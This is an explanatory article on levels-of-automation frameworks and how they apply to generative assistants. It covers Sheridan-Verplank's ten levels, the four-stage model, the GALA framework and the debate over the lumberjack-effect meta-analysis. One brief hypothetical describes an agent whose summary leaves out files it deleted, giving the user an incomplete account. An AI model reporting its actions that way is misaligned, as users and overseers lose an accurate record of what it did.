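# Levels of automation and AI assistants: the classical scales and their proposed replacements

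## What are levels of automation, and where did the ten-level scale come from?

A level of automation is a rank on a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Engineers have used such scales since the late 1970s to describe cockpits, control rooms and cars. The best known has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They were writing about underwater machines, but the scale and others based on it now appear in discussions of chatbots.

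Janssen, Donker and colleagues, in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, follow the Encyclopaedia Britannica in defining automation as the use of machines for tasks that people once did or, increasingly, for tasks that would otherwise be impossible. The machine doesn't need a computer, though power plant monitors, drones and chatbots all have one. The second half of the definition matters for AI because it isn't always clear which human job the machine has taken over. For example, a program that writes five versions of a letter in ten seconds does something no secretary ever did.

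Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding how to divide a task between people and machines. The psychologist Paul Fitts made an early attempt at this in 1951, in work on air traffic control, by listing what people do better and what machines do better. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, considers the list well out of date because sensors and computers have overtaken people on many of the items that Fitts gave to humans. Janssen and colleagues point out that researchers also disagree about the criteria for dividing the work, which could include speed, cost, training and whether people keep their skills. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, saw little progress on the problem in the sixty-odd years since engineers had recognised it.

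A generative assistant is a general-purpose product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that uses a generative AI model to answer requests in ordinary language. An agent is a generative assistant that also uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages.

### Remote hands on the seabed

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person operates from somewhere else. In the 1970s, teleoperators were attractive for underwater work because human divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submarine could go deeper, but its pressure hull and life support made it far more expensive than a remotely controlled version.

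Teleoperators were clumsy. Their cameras worked poorly in murky water, their mechanical hands were slow compared with human hands, and delay and noise degraded the link to the operator. Fixed automation could do the repetitive jobs, but many jobs on the seabed were different every time. Engineers could not send a robot down to work alone either, because nobody knew how to build one that could handle a one-off task, and failures at sea were very costly.

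The remaining middle option was to add a modest amount of computing to the teleoperator and keep the person for planning and the harder decisions. Sheridan called this supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the term by analogy with a boss and staff. The boss gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the boss. How closely the boss has to be involved depends on how intelligent the staff are. The human supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened to plan better next time.

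A thesis project in the same MIT laboratory shows what this looked like. T. L. Brooks was building SUPERMAN, a system that let an operator teach a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and then entered commands to grasp, turn through 180 degrees, pull outwards and check the force. If the arm met more than a certain resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program repeated the turn until the nut was free. Once they had entered the commands, the operator could run the whole routine by pressing one button, and could take over at any point by pulling on the control stick.

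That arrangement is hard to call either manual or automatic. The person decided nearly everything in advance. The computer then did all the work and decided only whether the nut had come off. The ten levels were a vocabulary for describing such in-between cases.

### The ten levels

The wording that most people know comes from a later paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In plain words, it goes like this:

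| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing one and carrying it out |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among the few and carrying one out |
| 4 | Suggests a single option | Following the suggestion or ignoring it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
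| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stopping the action before time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Finding out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Hearing whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The steps between levels don't all change the same thing. Up to Level 4, the levels differ in who comes up with the options and how far the computer narrows them down, while the person still chooses and acts. At Level 5, the computer carries out the action, but only if the person approves.

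If the person doesn't respond, the action goes ahead at Level 6 but not at Level 5. For somebody who is busy or away, that may well be the biggest step on the whole scale, though it counts as one step like any other. From Level 7 upwards, the person has no say before the action. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in how much the person hears about it later, and at Level 10 the computer doesn't tell them at all. A single number therefore has to cover who generates the options, who chooses, who can veto, and who finds out.

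Sheridan also printed a nine-level version of the list in 2014. At its Level 3, the computer ranks the alternatives instead of narrowing them down. This version omits the level at which the computer decides whether to inform the human, so the level at which the computer ignores the human moves from 10 to 9. Calling a system "Level 9" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which list they mean.

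### What the one-line version left out

Unlike the list above, Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table had one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's beside the description of each level, with arrows between the columns to show how the work flowed. It used a few functions, such as requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party.

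Level 6 is more detailed in the original table than in the 2000 version, where it is a single line in which the computer allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts. In the original, the person may first ask the computer to select an action. The computer gets the options, selects an action and tells the person its choice, which the person can approve. The computer then starts the action if the person approves or if the time runs out without an objection.

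The rule is the same in both versions, but the original table shows two details that are easy to miss in the one-line version. The person may have started the exchange, and explicit approval and silence are separate ways to reach the same action. An interface designer would want to know both details, because a screen that asks for approval is different from one that counts down to automatic action.

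The two ends of the scale also changed. At Level 1 in the 1978 version, the human did the whole job up to handing it to the computer to implement. Even the lowest level had a computer driving the arm, which makes sense for a teleoperator. In the 2000 version, Level 1 has no computer assistance at all. At the top level, the computer in the 1978 version decided whether to do the job and whether to tell the human about it, while in the 2000 version it ignores the human.

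Parasuraman and colleagues trimmed the list because they wanted a general model that also separated four kinds of work a machine can take over, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. But every line now had the computer as its subject. The person appears only as someone who approves, vetoes or is informed, which makes it tempting to read the list as a series of stages that machines advance through.

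The compact version is the one that spread. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), which argues that more automation need not mean less human control, takes its summary of the "Sheridan-Verplank levels" from the 2000 paper. Shneiderman also admits repeating the one-dimensional view in a textbook.

Shneiderman quotes Sheridan as commenting in 2000 that "surprisingly, the level descriptions as published have been taken more seriously than were expected". Sheridan (2000), in *Function allocation*, described a similar response to Fitts's list. He objected that many engineers treated it as a kind of gospel, although Fitts and his co-workers had hedged it and had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, Sheridan explained in 2018 that he had never intended the levels as "a prescription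 for designing automation".

These remarks deserve some caution, and even if they describe Sheridan's intent accurately, they don't settle what the scale is good for. He made them decades after the event, and the last of them came when the scale was already under heavy criticism. He also co-wrote the 2000 paper, in which Parasuraman and colleagues offered designers an "objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far, which sounds much like a prescription. Perhaps he thought of the fuller model as guidance and the bare list as an illustration.

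### Three things an assistant does

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler and gets three drafts back. This looks like Level 3, because the computer offers a few options and the user picks one and sends it.

But Level 3 is supposed to differ from Level 2, where the computer offers a complete set of options. A complete set is possible for an autopilot, which has a finite list of modes, but nobody could list every possible letter to a landlord. The assistant wrote its three options rather than selecting them from a list, and the user can't easily tell what a fourth might have been.

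The level also depends on how the task is defined. If the task is getting a letter to the landlord, the person still decides and acts. If it is composing the letter, the computer has already finished it, choosing every word without asking and then showing the result, which is closer to Level 7. Both descriptions seem reasonable, and they are four levels apart.

Sending a message after approval is much easier to place, because it closely matches the wording of Level 5. Singh's *The fastest way from decision to done* describes a feature of this type in Computer, an assistant sold by the software company DevRev. Computer prepares an action, and the user then approves, modifies or rejects it. This is the vendor's account of the design, not evidence of how carefully customers read before they click. Approving and rejecting fit Level 5. Modifying has no obvious place on the scale, since a user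 who rewrites the second paragraph before pressing send has written part of the message as well as approved it.

Small changes to such a feature can move it up the scale. Adding a ten-second countdown, after which the message goes out unless the user cancels, makes it Level 6. If the user ticks a box marked "don't ask me again", every later message goes out at Level 7 or above, depending on what the assistant reports.

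The third behaviour is acting first and reporting afterwards. An agent that tidies a folder and then lists every file it moved is at Level 7. If it keeps a log but reports the moves only when the user asks, it is at Level 8. The scale fits all three behaviours fairly well.

An agent's report is often a summary written by the AI model, and summaries leave things out. If the agent moved forty files, deleted two duplicates and mentioned only the moves, its designers may have intended Level 7, but the user got something closer to Level 9, where the computer determines what the person hears. The scale distinguishes these levels, but someone would have to compare the summary with the log to find out which one applies, because the product's settings would look the same either way.

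In each of these cases the level applies to a single decision, just as the 1978 table graded one decisive step at a time. An agent's long job may contain hundreds of such steps. The user might approve the overall plan at Level 5 while the agent makes each edit at Level 7, and a single number for the whole job would not show both.

### Description, prediction and guidance

People might want at least three things from a scale, and how much any of this matters depends on which of them they want. It helps to test for each one separately.

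The first is description, which means that two informed people looking at the same system should assign it the same level, and that the level should capture what matters about how person and machine divide the work. The scale describes the message that waits for approval well, but it describes the letter to the landlord badly.

Using the levels for prediction is more demanding, because knowing a system's level should then help to forecast how people will perform with it: how quickly they work, how many errors they let through, and how well they cope when the machine fails. Sheridan made such a claim in 2014, when he wrote that much research implies that some intermediate level is best. Only experiments that resemble the work in question can support this. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the existing studies, mostly done in laboratories, apply to complex work systems.

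The last test is whether a scale gives guidance to a designer choosing between arrangements or a regulator writing a rule. Sheridan himself had become pessimistic about this by 2018. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes a commentary in which he argued that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

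A scale could pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, Level 5 describes DevRev's approval button very well, but a designer can't tell from the level whether users will read the message before they press it.

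## Do the four stages of automation describe what a generative assistant does?

A single level of automation for a whole job hides too much, so in 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work a machine can take over into four stages and gave each its own level. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. They follow a simplified picture of how people handle a task, in which a person notices something, makes sense of it, chooses a response and responds.

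Buying a train ticket involves all four stages. The traveller looks up the trains, works out which ones arrive in time, picks one and pays. A website that lists every departure does most of the first stage. A journey planner that also removes the trains arriving too late does some of the second. If it recommends the 8.15, it has begun the third. An app that buys a ticket for the 8.15 every weekday carries out the fourth, although the traveller chose that train months ago.

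The four levels, written in order, form a profile. On a scale from 1 to 10, the weekday app might score (1, 1, 1, 7), because the traveller gathered the information, analysed it and decided what to buy, and the app buys the ticket and then sends a receipt.

The ten classical levels describe decisions, so a "Level 7" for acquiring information has no agreed meaning. It isn't obvious, for example, what it would mean for a radar to wait for a veto before it collects data. For the stages other than decision, Parasuraman and colleagues gave examples rather than ten worded levels. Their example for action was a photocopier, where a person can sort, collate and staple the pages by hand or leave any of those jobs to the machine.

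Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, human factors engineers at Airbus Defence and Space, tried to fix this in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (2024). They kept the four stages but defined six levels for each, from 0 (no support) to 5 (fully automated). For acquiring and analysing information, the upper levels depend on whether the person can see and change the criteria the system uses. The person can change them at Level 3, only see them at Level 4, and do neither at Level 5.

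The Arrival Manager helps air traffic controllers put incoming aircraft in order. It gathers flight plans, radar and weather data, calculates a landing sequence, and advises, for instance, that a flight should lose two minutes. The controller approves the advice and gives the instructions to the crew. In their worked example, Ruscio and colleagues grade the tool 3 for acquiring information, 5 for analysing it, 2 for selecting a decision and 0 for carrying it out, which is much more informative than calling it "Level 3".

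Researchers can still disagree about a system's profile. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) grades REsCUE, an aid for executive coaches, at Level 10 for acquiring and analysing information and Level 1 for the other two stages. The system picks out cues during a coaching session, and the coach interprets them and decides whether to ask another question. But if the coach has to work out what a cue means, the coach is still doing some of the analysis, and Level 10 looks too high for that stage. Ruscio and colleagues observe that even experts have trouble telling levels and types of automation apart in some existing frameworks.

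### How a designer was supposed to use it

The 2000 model came with a procedure. A designer first asks which stages to automate and picks a tentative level for each, then considers how those levels would affect the person. These effects are the primary criteria and include mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening in the task and what will happen next), complacency about checking the machine, and loss of skill.

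After adjusting the levels, the designer applies the secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. The designer may then have to repeat earlier steps. For example, a reliable system might seem to justify a high level of automation for selecting decisions, but reliability also makes people stop checking, so the designer has to reconsider complacency.

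Parasuraman and colleagues said that the model does not prescribe what to automate in a particular system. Two engineers could work through the same criteria, weigh skill loss against workload differently, and end up with different profiles. Parasuraman and colleagues claimed only that this procedure gave a better basis for design than automating whatever the technology allows or whatever saves the most money.

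*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes many AI systems that automate the whole of a data analysis and leave the user to make sense of the result and decide what to do. One kind finds students who need help, and teachers then work out why they need it and how to help. According to the survey, none of the researchers behind these systems had investigated what users wanted. They assumed users wanted a recommendation at the end of an automatic analysis.

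### Which of two designs is more automated?

People still want to say that one system is more automated than another, and researchers need to say it if they are going to test whether more automation is better or worse. The term for this overall ranking is degree of automation. It rests on three postulates, each of which assumes that everything else is equal:

1. A higher level is more automation.
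2. A later stage is more automation.
3. It follows that higher levels combined with more automated stages are more automation.

The four stages work well for the Arrival Manager. Ruscio and colleagues consider an upgrade in which the software selects instructions that stand unless the controller vetoes them, and sends arrival times to the aircraft itself. The upgrade changes the profile from (3, 5, 2, 0) to (3, 5, 3, 4) on their six-level scale. Two numbers rise and none falls, so the upgraded version is clearly more automated.

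The postulates do not cover cases where one system has the higher level and the other has the later stage. Suppose a company is considering two designs for an assistant to help its staff with customer complaints. The levels below are illustrative and apply the wording of the ten-level scale loosely to cover all four stages.

| Stage | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | **8:** gathers the order history, messages and returns policy, and lists them only if asked | **2:** lists every record about the customer, and the person chooses what to read |
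| Analysing it | **8:** works out what went wrong, and explains only if asked | **2:** lists every policy clause that could apply, and the person works out which ones do |
| Selecting a decision | **4:** suggests one remedy in a drafted reply | **1:** does nothing |
| Carrying out the action | **1:** does nothing, and the person sends the reply | **7:** pays the refund the person has decided on, then reports it |

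Design A has the profile (8, 8, 4, 1) and Design B has (2, 2, 1, 7). A manager counting the hours saved would probably call A more automated, but an auditor might say B is, because only B can move money.

Whether A or B has the higher total depends on how much each stage counts. If all the stages count equally, A scores 21 and B scores 12. If action counts *w* times as much as each of the other stages, A scores 20 + *w* and B scores 5 + 7*w*, so B scores higher whenever *w* is greater than 2.5. Nobody has justified a value for *w*, so it is unclear whether carrying out an action should count twice or three times as much as analysing a complaint. Adding the levels is itself dubious, because they are ranks and the steps between them differ in size.

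This applies beyond the example. Four stages with ten levels each give 10,000 possible profiles. One profile is higher than another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. The longest sequence in which each profile is higher than the last contains only 37 of these profiles. It starts at (1, 1, 1, 1), whose levels add up to 4, and ends at (10, 10, 10, 10), whose levels add up to 40. Each step adds at least 1 to the total, so there can be at most 36 steps.

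Most pairs of profiles can't be ranked by comparing them stage by stage. At a single stage, the first level is no higher than the second in 55 of the 100 possible pairs. For two profiles picked at random, the chance that this holds at all four stages is 0.55⁴, or about 9%, and the chance is the same in the other direction. Two random profiles can therefore be ranked about 18% of the time. The postulate about later stages would settle the order of some of the remaining pairs, but not of a pair like A and B.

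In real products, levels tend to rise together across the stages, because a machine that carries out an action has often gathered the information for it too. The ranking therefore works more often than the 18% of the time expected if levels were random. But the exceptions matter in offices, which often buy research software and payment software separately. A single ranking needs weights for the stages, and the model doesn't supply any.

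### All four stages in one answer

The stage model was made for systems such as cockpits and control rooms, where one piece of equipment collects the data and another carries out the command. A generative assistant may perform every stage within one paragraph of output. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI automates all four stages at once.

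They also argue that this happens under conditions that automation researchers haven't studied. The classical findings, including the claim that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails, came from studies of trained operators working in bounded domains. Nearly a billion people now use generative AI, mostly without training and on any subject they like. Pak and colleagues leave open whether the old effects persist, get stronger or change in these conditions. Their article is a commentary that sets out research questions, so it gives a reason to doubt the old predictions but doesn't show that they fail.

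Some of the earlier participants also had little training. In most of the laboratory studies that Jamieson and Skraaning criticise in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the participants were students with a few hours of practice. Those students differ less from a first-time chatbot user than an airline pilot does.

Whether an assistant automates all four stages depends largely on how the last one is defined. Parasuraman and colleagues called it action implementation and wrote that automating it typically replaces a person's hand or voice. Pak and colleagues call it action *specification*. If that means spelling out exactly what to do or say, then an assistant that drafts a reply has automated the stage, regardless of who sends it.

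The change of name greatly affects the complaint example. Under the original definition, Design A scores 1 for action because the person sends the reply. Under the new one, it might score 8 because the assistant has written every word. Its profile would then be (8, 8, 4, 8), higher than Design B's at every stage, and the ordering problem would disappear. Yet Design B is still the only one that can pay out money. Anyone worried about what an assistant might do without permission therefore needs the original definition, while the new one suits someone worried about how little the user has to think.

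A generative assistant often has no action to implement. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an analysis of a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. According to the paper, people use generative AI at work mainly to create, process and communicate information, and much less to automate whole jobs from end to end.

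When someone asks an assistant why their bread didn't rise, the same score of 1 for action could mean either that the person still has to do the baking or that they were only curious and nobody is going to act. When someone asks for a poem, the text is the whole product, and it is hard to say whether writing it was a decision or an action.

A profession can settle which stages apply by defining where a task ends. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of AI tools that help hospitals check patients' medicines, applies only three of the four stages. Gathering the list of medicines counts as acquiring information, finding discrepancies as analysing it, and resolving them as selecting a decision. Updating the records and telling the care team fall outside the core task. This works because pharmacists and doctors already agree on what the task is, but there is no such agreement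 about the tasks people bring to a chat assistant.

The earlier stages also overlap. Suppose an employee asks what the returns policy says about late parcels, and the assistant replies that the policy allows a full refund after ten days, so a refund would be reasonable here. The employee asked only for information, but the answer also contains an analysis of the case and a recommendation, and the employee may not notice where one turns into the next.

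*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* goes further, arguing that generative AI influences decisions while people are still forming them, by making some options more noticeable, framing the trade-offs and offering reasons that sound coherent. It describes books, experts and search engines as relatively static by comparison. That seems wrong about experts, since a solicitor also listens to a client's answers and adjusts the advice. But the argument does reveal a weakness in the profile, because an assistant can affect the decision without making a suggestion that would earn it a 4.

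Overlap alone doesn't invalidate the model, because Parasuraman and colleagues accepted that the stages of most tasks overlap in time and offered the four as a simplification for designers. In practice, though, nobody can set the level of automation for each stage separately when the stages all arrive in one block of text. Designers can separate them again by making an agent show the records it found, then its interpretation of them, then a proposed remedy, and wait after each. The four stages would then describe that agent quite well, because its designers built it around them.

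### The prompt changes the profile

Designers of older decision aids set the automation profile before anyone used the product. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* that general-purpose AI moves much of this choice to the user, who decides what to delegate with each prompt. In their example, one person hands over the decision by asking the assistant to write an exercise plan, while another keeps it by writing a plan and asking the same assistant for criticism.

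An experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how much the surrounding design affects these requests. The 800 participants, recruited online, had 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation about getting food aid into a refugee camp, using 15 documents totaling about 7,000 words. One group had no AI, and another had a chat assistant. A third had the chat assistant and a finished AI analysis, laid out according to frameworks that professional negotiators use. The last group had the chat assistant and an empty version of the same layout, which the AI filled in during the conversation.

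The researchers then scored written answers by how many of the relevant points they covered. People with AI covered 3.65 percentage points more than those without, and the two groups with the professional layout covered 2.36 percentage points more than the chat-only group. The gains are small, and many people dropped out, at different rates across the groups, so these results shouldn't carry too much weight.

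All three AI groups chatted with the same underlying model, but their requests differed. The chat-only group mostly used it to simplify or explain the documents. The group with the empty layout asked for a much wider range of analysis, such as why the other side might resist an offer or what package to propose. In samples of three messages per person, this group's requests covered an average of 1.68 of four kinds of analysis, compared with 0.91 in the chat-only group and 0.88 in the group that received the finished analysis. In the chat-only group, 18% never used the assistant, so their profile was all ones.

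A profile therefore describes a single exchange between a person and an assistant. The product can at best be given a range of levels for each stage, which the Airbus framework allows. For a general chat assistant with no tools, the range for the first three stages would run from the bottom of the scale nearly to the top, which is too wide to be very informative. But the action stage would stay at level 1 whatever the user typed, because the assistant cannot send or pay for anything.

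The last stage, action implementation, is the most useful one for describing a product. An assistant's tools and permissions limit the actions it can carry out, and anyone can check what they are. How much thinking the assistant takes over depends on what people ask for, and finding that out requires watching them use it.

### Finding where the person stopped thinking

The stages may be more useful for examining what the person did than for rating the assistant. Suppose someone at the complaints desk sends a reply written by Design A that offers a refund to a customer who wanted a replacement. The person may not have read the complaint, may have read it but accepted the assistant's account of what the customer was unhappy about, or may not have considered any remedy besides the one in the draft. Each of these failures belongs to a different stage and needs a different repair. If the person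 never saw the complaint, the screen needs to show it beside the draft, and if they read it but never considered a replacement, the screen needs to show the alternatives.

There is some evidence that generative AI reduces effort more for some kinds of thinking than for others. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), collecting 936 examples of using generative AI at work. The workers rated how much effort six kinds of thinking took compared with doing the task without AI. They reported less effort for comprehension (organising and understanding ideas) in 79% of the examples they rated, and for evaluation (judging and checking quality) in 55%. They reported more effort for evaluation in about 16% of examples, compared with 4% for recalling information.

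A single rating of how much the AI helped would have hidden that difference. Still, the six kinds of thinking come from a classification of educational goals and don't match the four stages exactly. The workers also reported their own effort from memory. Lee and colleagues point out that less effort might mean that people thought just as much with better support, handed the thinking over, or thought less. The survey can therefore suggest where people may have thought less, but it can't show that they did.

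The written comments described a change in the work as well as a reduction. People spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it. They solved fewer problems themselves and spent more effort fitting the AI's answers into their own work. Parasuraman and colleagues had warned that automation changes what people do and doesn't just replace it, but their model has no separate stage for verification. A profile of (8, 8, 4, 1) therefore records what the assistant took over but omits the new work of checking it.

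That job is easy to neglect. In the negotiation experiment, only 72 of the 2,992 messages to the assistants (2.4%) asked the AI to check, defend, correct or support a claim. People may have checked other claims themselves, since they had the documents in front of them. But a designer who wants people to verify an analysis probably shouldn't wait for them to ask the assistant for help.

Jamieson and Skraaning object more generally to grading each stage separately. They worry that using several scales instead of one will lead researchers to describe unique arrangements of people and machines and lose the general predictions that designers wanted. This worry has some force, because researchers will only ever test a handful of the 10,000 profiles. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach he had helped to create. He argued that simplifying the model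 in some respects and elaborating it in others could answer some of the doubts that the engineer David Kaber had raised about its use in design.

How well the 2000 procedure works for a generative assistant depends on who is designing it. The company with the complaints desk can follow the procedure fairly closely. It can test the drafts on old complaints to see how often they are wrong, and it knows what a mistaken refund costs. If it finds that staff have stopped reading, it could also make them write down what went wrong before they see the assistant's version. The firm that sells the general-purpose assistant has no bounded task to analyse. Its users might ask for a limerick or the dose of a medicine, and the consequences of a wrong answer are different for each.

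## Does more automation predict how well people perform?

A well-known prediction associated with the classical scales is that more automation improves people's performance while it works but harms it more when it fails. Researchers call this the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. If this holds, designers can use a system's degree of automation to anticipate some problems before anyone has used the system.

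In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate the idea with software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. While the software works, surgeons using a more automated version should be faster and more accurate and find the work easier. If it makes a mistake, they should do worse than surgeons using a less automated version.

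In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens gave several reasons why people cope badly when automation fails unexpectedly. They stop watching a system that is nearly always right, so they don't notice the failure. They also understand the situation less well, because people remember an action better when they choose it themselves than when they watch a machine choose it. Eventually they lose the skill to do the job by hand. Losing the skill probably takes months or years, but the other effects could appear in an afternoon, so they are much easier to study in a laboratory.

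### Pooling 18 experiments

The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Wickens and colleagues published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

The researchers first ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with fully manual work at 0. No experiment compared a higher level of automation at an early stage with a lower level at a later stage, so they didn't have to rank a pair like Design A and Design B for the complaints desk.

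They then ranked the same conditions by outcomes such as how well people did the task. Two conditions tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 when they put every pair in the same order to −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order, with 0 meaning no overall tendency. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do best with the highest but equally well with the other two. Two of the three pairs fit the prediction that people perform better with more automation, and the third is a tie, so tau is .816 after the usual correction for ties. If an experiment has two conditions, tau can only be 1, 0 or −1.

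Averaging the taus for each outcome gave these results:

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the one for routine performance is by far the strongest. Routine performance improved with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, stayed about the same in three, and improved in one.

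The tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible when a theory makes a clear prediction, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and only the one for routine performance would then be below the usual threshold of .05.

The averages also don't show how large any effect is. An experiment in which automation saved two seconds could score the same as one in which it saved an hour, so a tau of .509 doesn't mean that people did 51% better. Designers need the sizes to judge whether more automation is worth having. Suppose a more automated assistant saves five minutes on each complaint it handles properly but adds four hours whenever it gets one wrong. The extra automation is then worth having if it fails less often than about once in 49 complaints. If a mistake adds only 40 minutes, it can fail as often as once in nine. The meta-analysis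 suggests that more automation has a drawback as well as a benefit, but a company can't use it to work out which is larger in its own case.

"Failure" also had a narrow meaning here. It meant that the automation had broken down completely and people had to do the task by hand. This resembles an assistant going offline, which users would notice. A generative assistant more often fails by giving a fluent but wrong answer. Some of the experiments measured whether people followed bad advice, but the meta-analysis counted those errors as signs of poor situation awareness. The third row of the table may therefore be more relevant than the second to someone worried about wrong answers.

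### The step from analysis to decision

The researchers looked separately at six experiments that compared automation of the analysis with automation of the decision or action. The pattern was much stronger in this group, where tau rose to .68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers therefore placed a critical boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. On this view, people can take over fairly well from a machine that has only analysed the situation, but struggle if it has been selecting actions for them.

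The boundary would be very useful to designers, but it is not yet well established. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −.90 is based on those two alone. The researchers also found the boundary by searching the data for something that might explain the differences between studies, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a tested result.

The results conflict with Sheridan's view that some intermediate level is best. The meta-analysis found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. It recommended that people who may have to take over keep some part in choosing actions and carrying them out, which is more specific than advising an intermediate level.

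At the complaints desk, an assistant that only explains what went wrong with an order should therefore be safer than one that also drafts the remedy. But a general-purpose assistant often does both without anyone planning it, as in the answer about late parcels.

### Students and licensed operators

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in 2018 that the experiments provided little evidence about complex work. Only four of the 18 used participants who weren't students, and one of those four used military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. The other three used air traffic controllers, airline pilots, and military personnel whose experience partly matched a futuristic task.

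Taken alone, these four experiments show no consistent pattern. For routine performance, their taus were −.816, 0, 0 and 1. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure, and its tau was 0. So there was almost no evidence for or against the claim that experts' performance suffers more when more automation fails.

Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the meta-analysis might support useful predictions for simple work environments, but they objected to applying those predictions to places like nuclear control rooms.

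Jamieson and Skraaning had been losing confidence in level of automation modelling for some time. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reviews four studies in nuclear plant simulators. In one of them, from 2009, automation took the simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers expected the operators to lose track of what was happening. They identified 17 probable cases of this, but performance did not drop as expected.

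In another, from 1998, specialists had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classifications from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done, how long they had been active and how often people had replaced them. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. Even if the trade-off is real, people can't use a system's degree of automation to predict anything until they agree on what that degree is.

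The remaining two studies tested computerised operating procedures, in which software guides staff through the steps of a task and may carry out some of them. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. It isn't very surprising that the drawbacks in the trade-off didn't appear, because most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the software.

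The second study used licensed crews in a full-scale simulator and appears to have been published later as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The crews used four versions of the procedures, one manual and three with increasing automation. They had to test the plant's pressure relief system, and one valve stuck open during the test. This stopped the software from continuing because the conditions for its next step weren't met. Later in the scenario, other faults required the same relief system, and the crew needed to close off the stuck valve quickly.

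More automation didn't make the crews significantly worse at handling the valve, and it didn't reduce their workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The study advised designers to be cautious about extending predictions from simple to complex work.

### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that this was not a proper test. Their most basic objection was that the valve had failed while the support software still worked. The trade-off concerns what happens when people lose the help they rely on, or when that help is wrong. Working software might well make people better at dealing with a broken valve.

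They also pointed out that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare the benefits of automation with its costs. There were only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference. The objection about routine performance seems hard to answer. Without that measure, an experiment can cast doubt on the predicted costs when automation fails, but it can't test whether those costs accompany better routine performance.

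The measure of situation awareness was also weak. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues argued that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator who worked out the problem only near the end of a scenario might also score well.

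Finally, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with the more automated procedures. Wickens and colleagues thought this result deserved more weight because it was the closest to the research question. That is fair, but the operators may also have disliked unfamiliar software. The disputed prediction is that operators perform worse with more automation, and these reports show only that they felt less involved.

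In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion. They accepted that the original test might have been weak for response time and task performance, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effects of automation were still far from significant (p = .78 for response time and p = .70 for task performance). They also complained of a double standard, because the meta-analysis had itself included many indirect measures of situation awareness.

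The extra data largely resolve the complaint about small numbers, but not the one about the valve. Later debate was about what counts as an automation failure.

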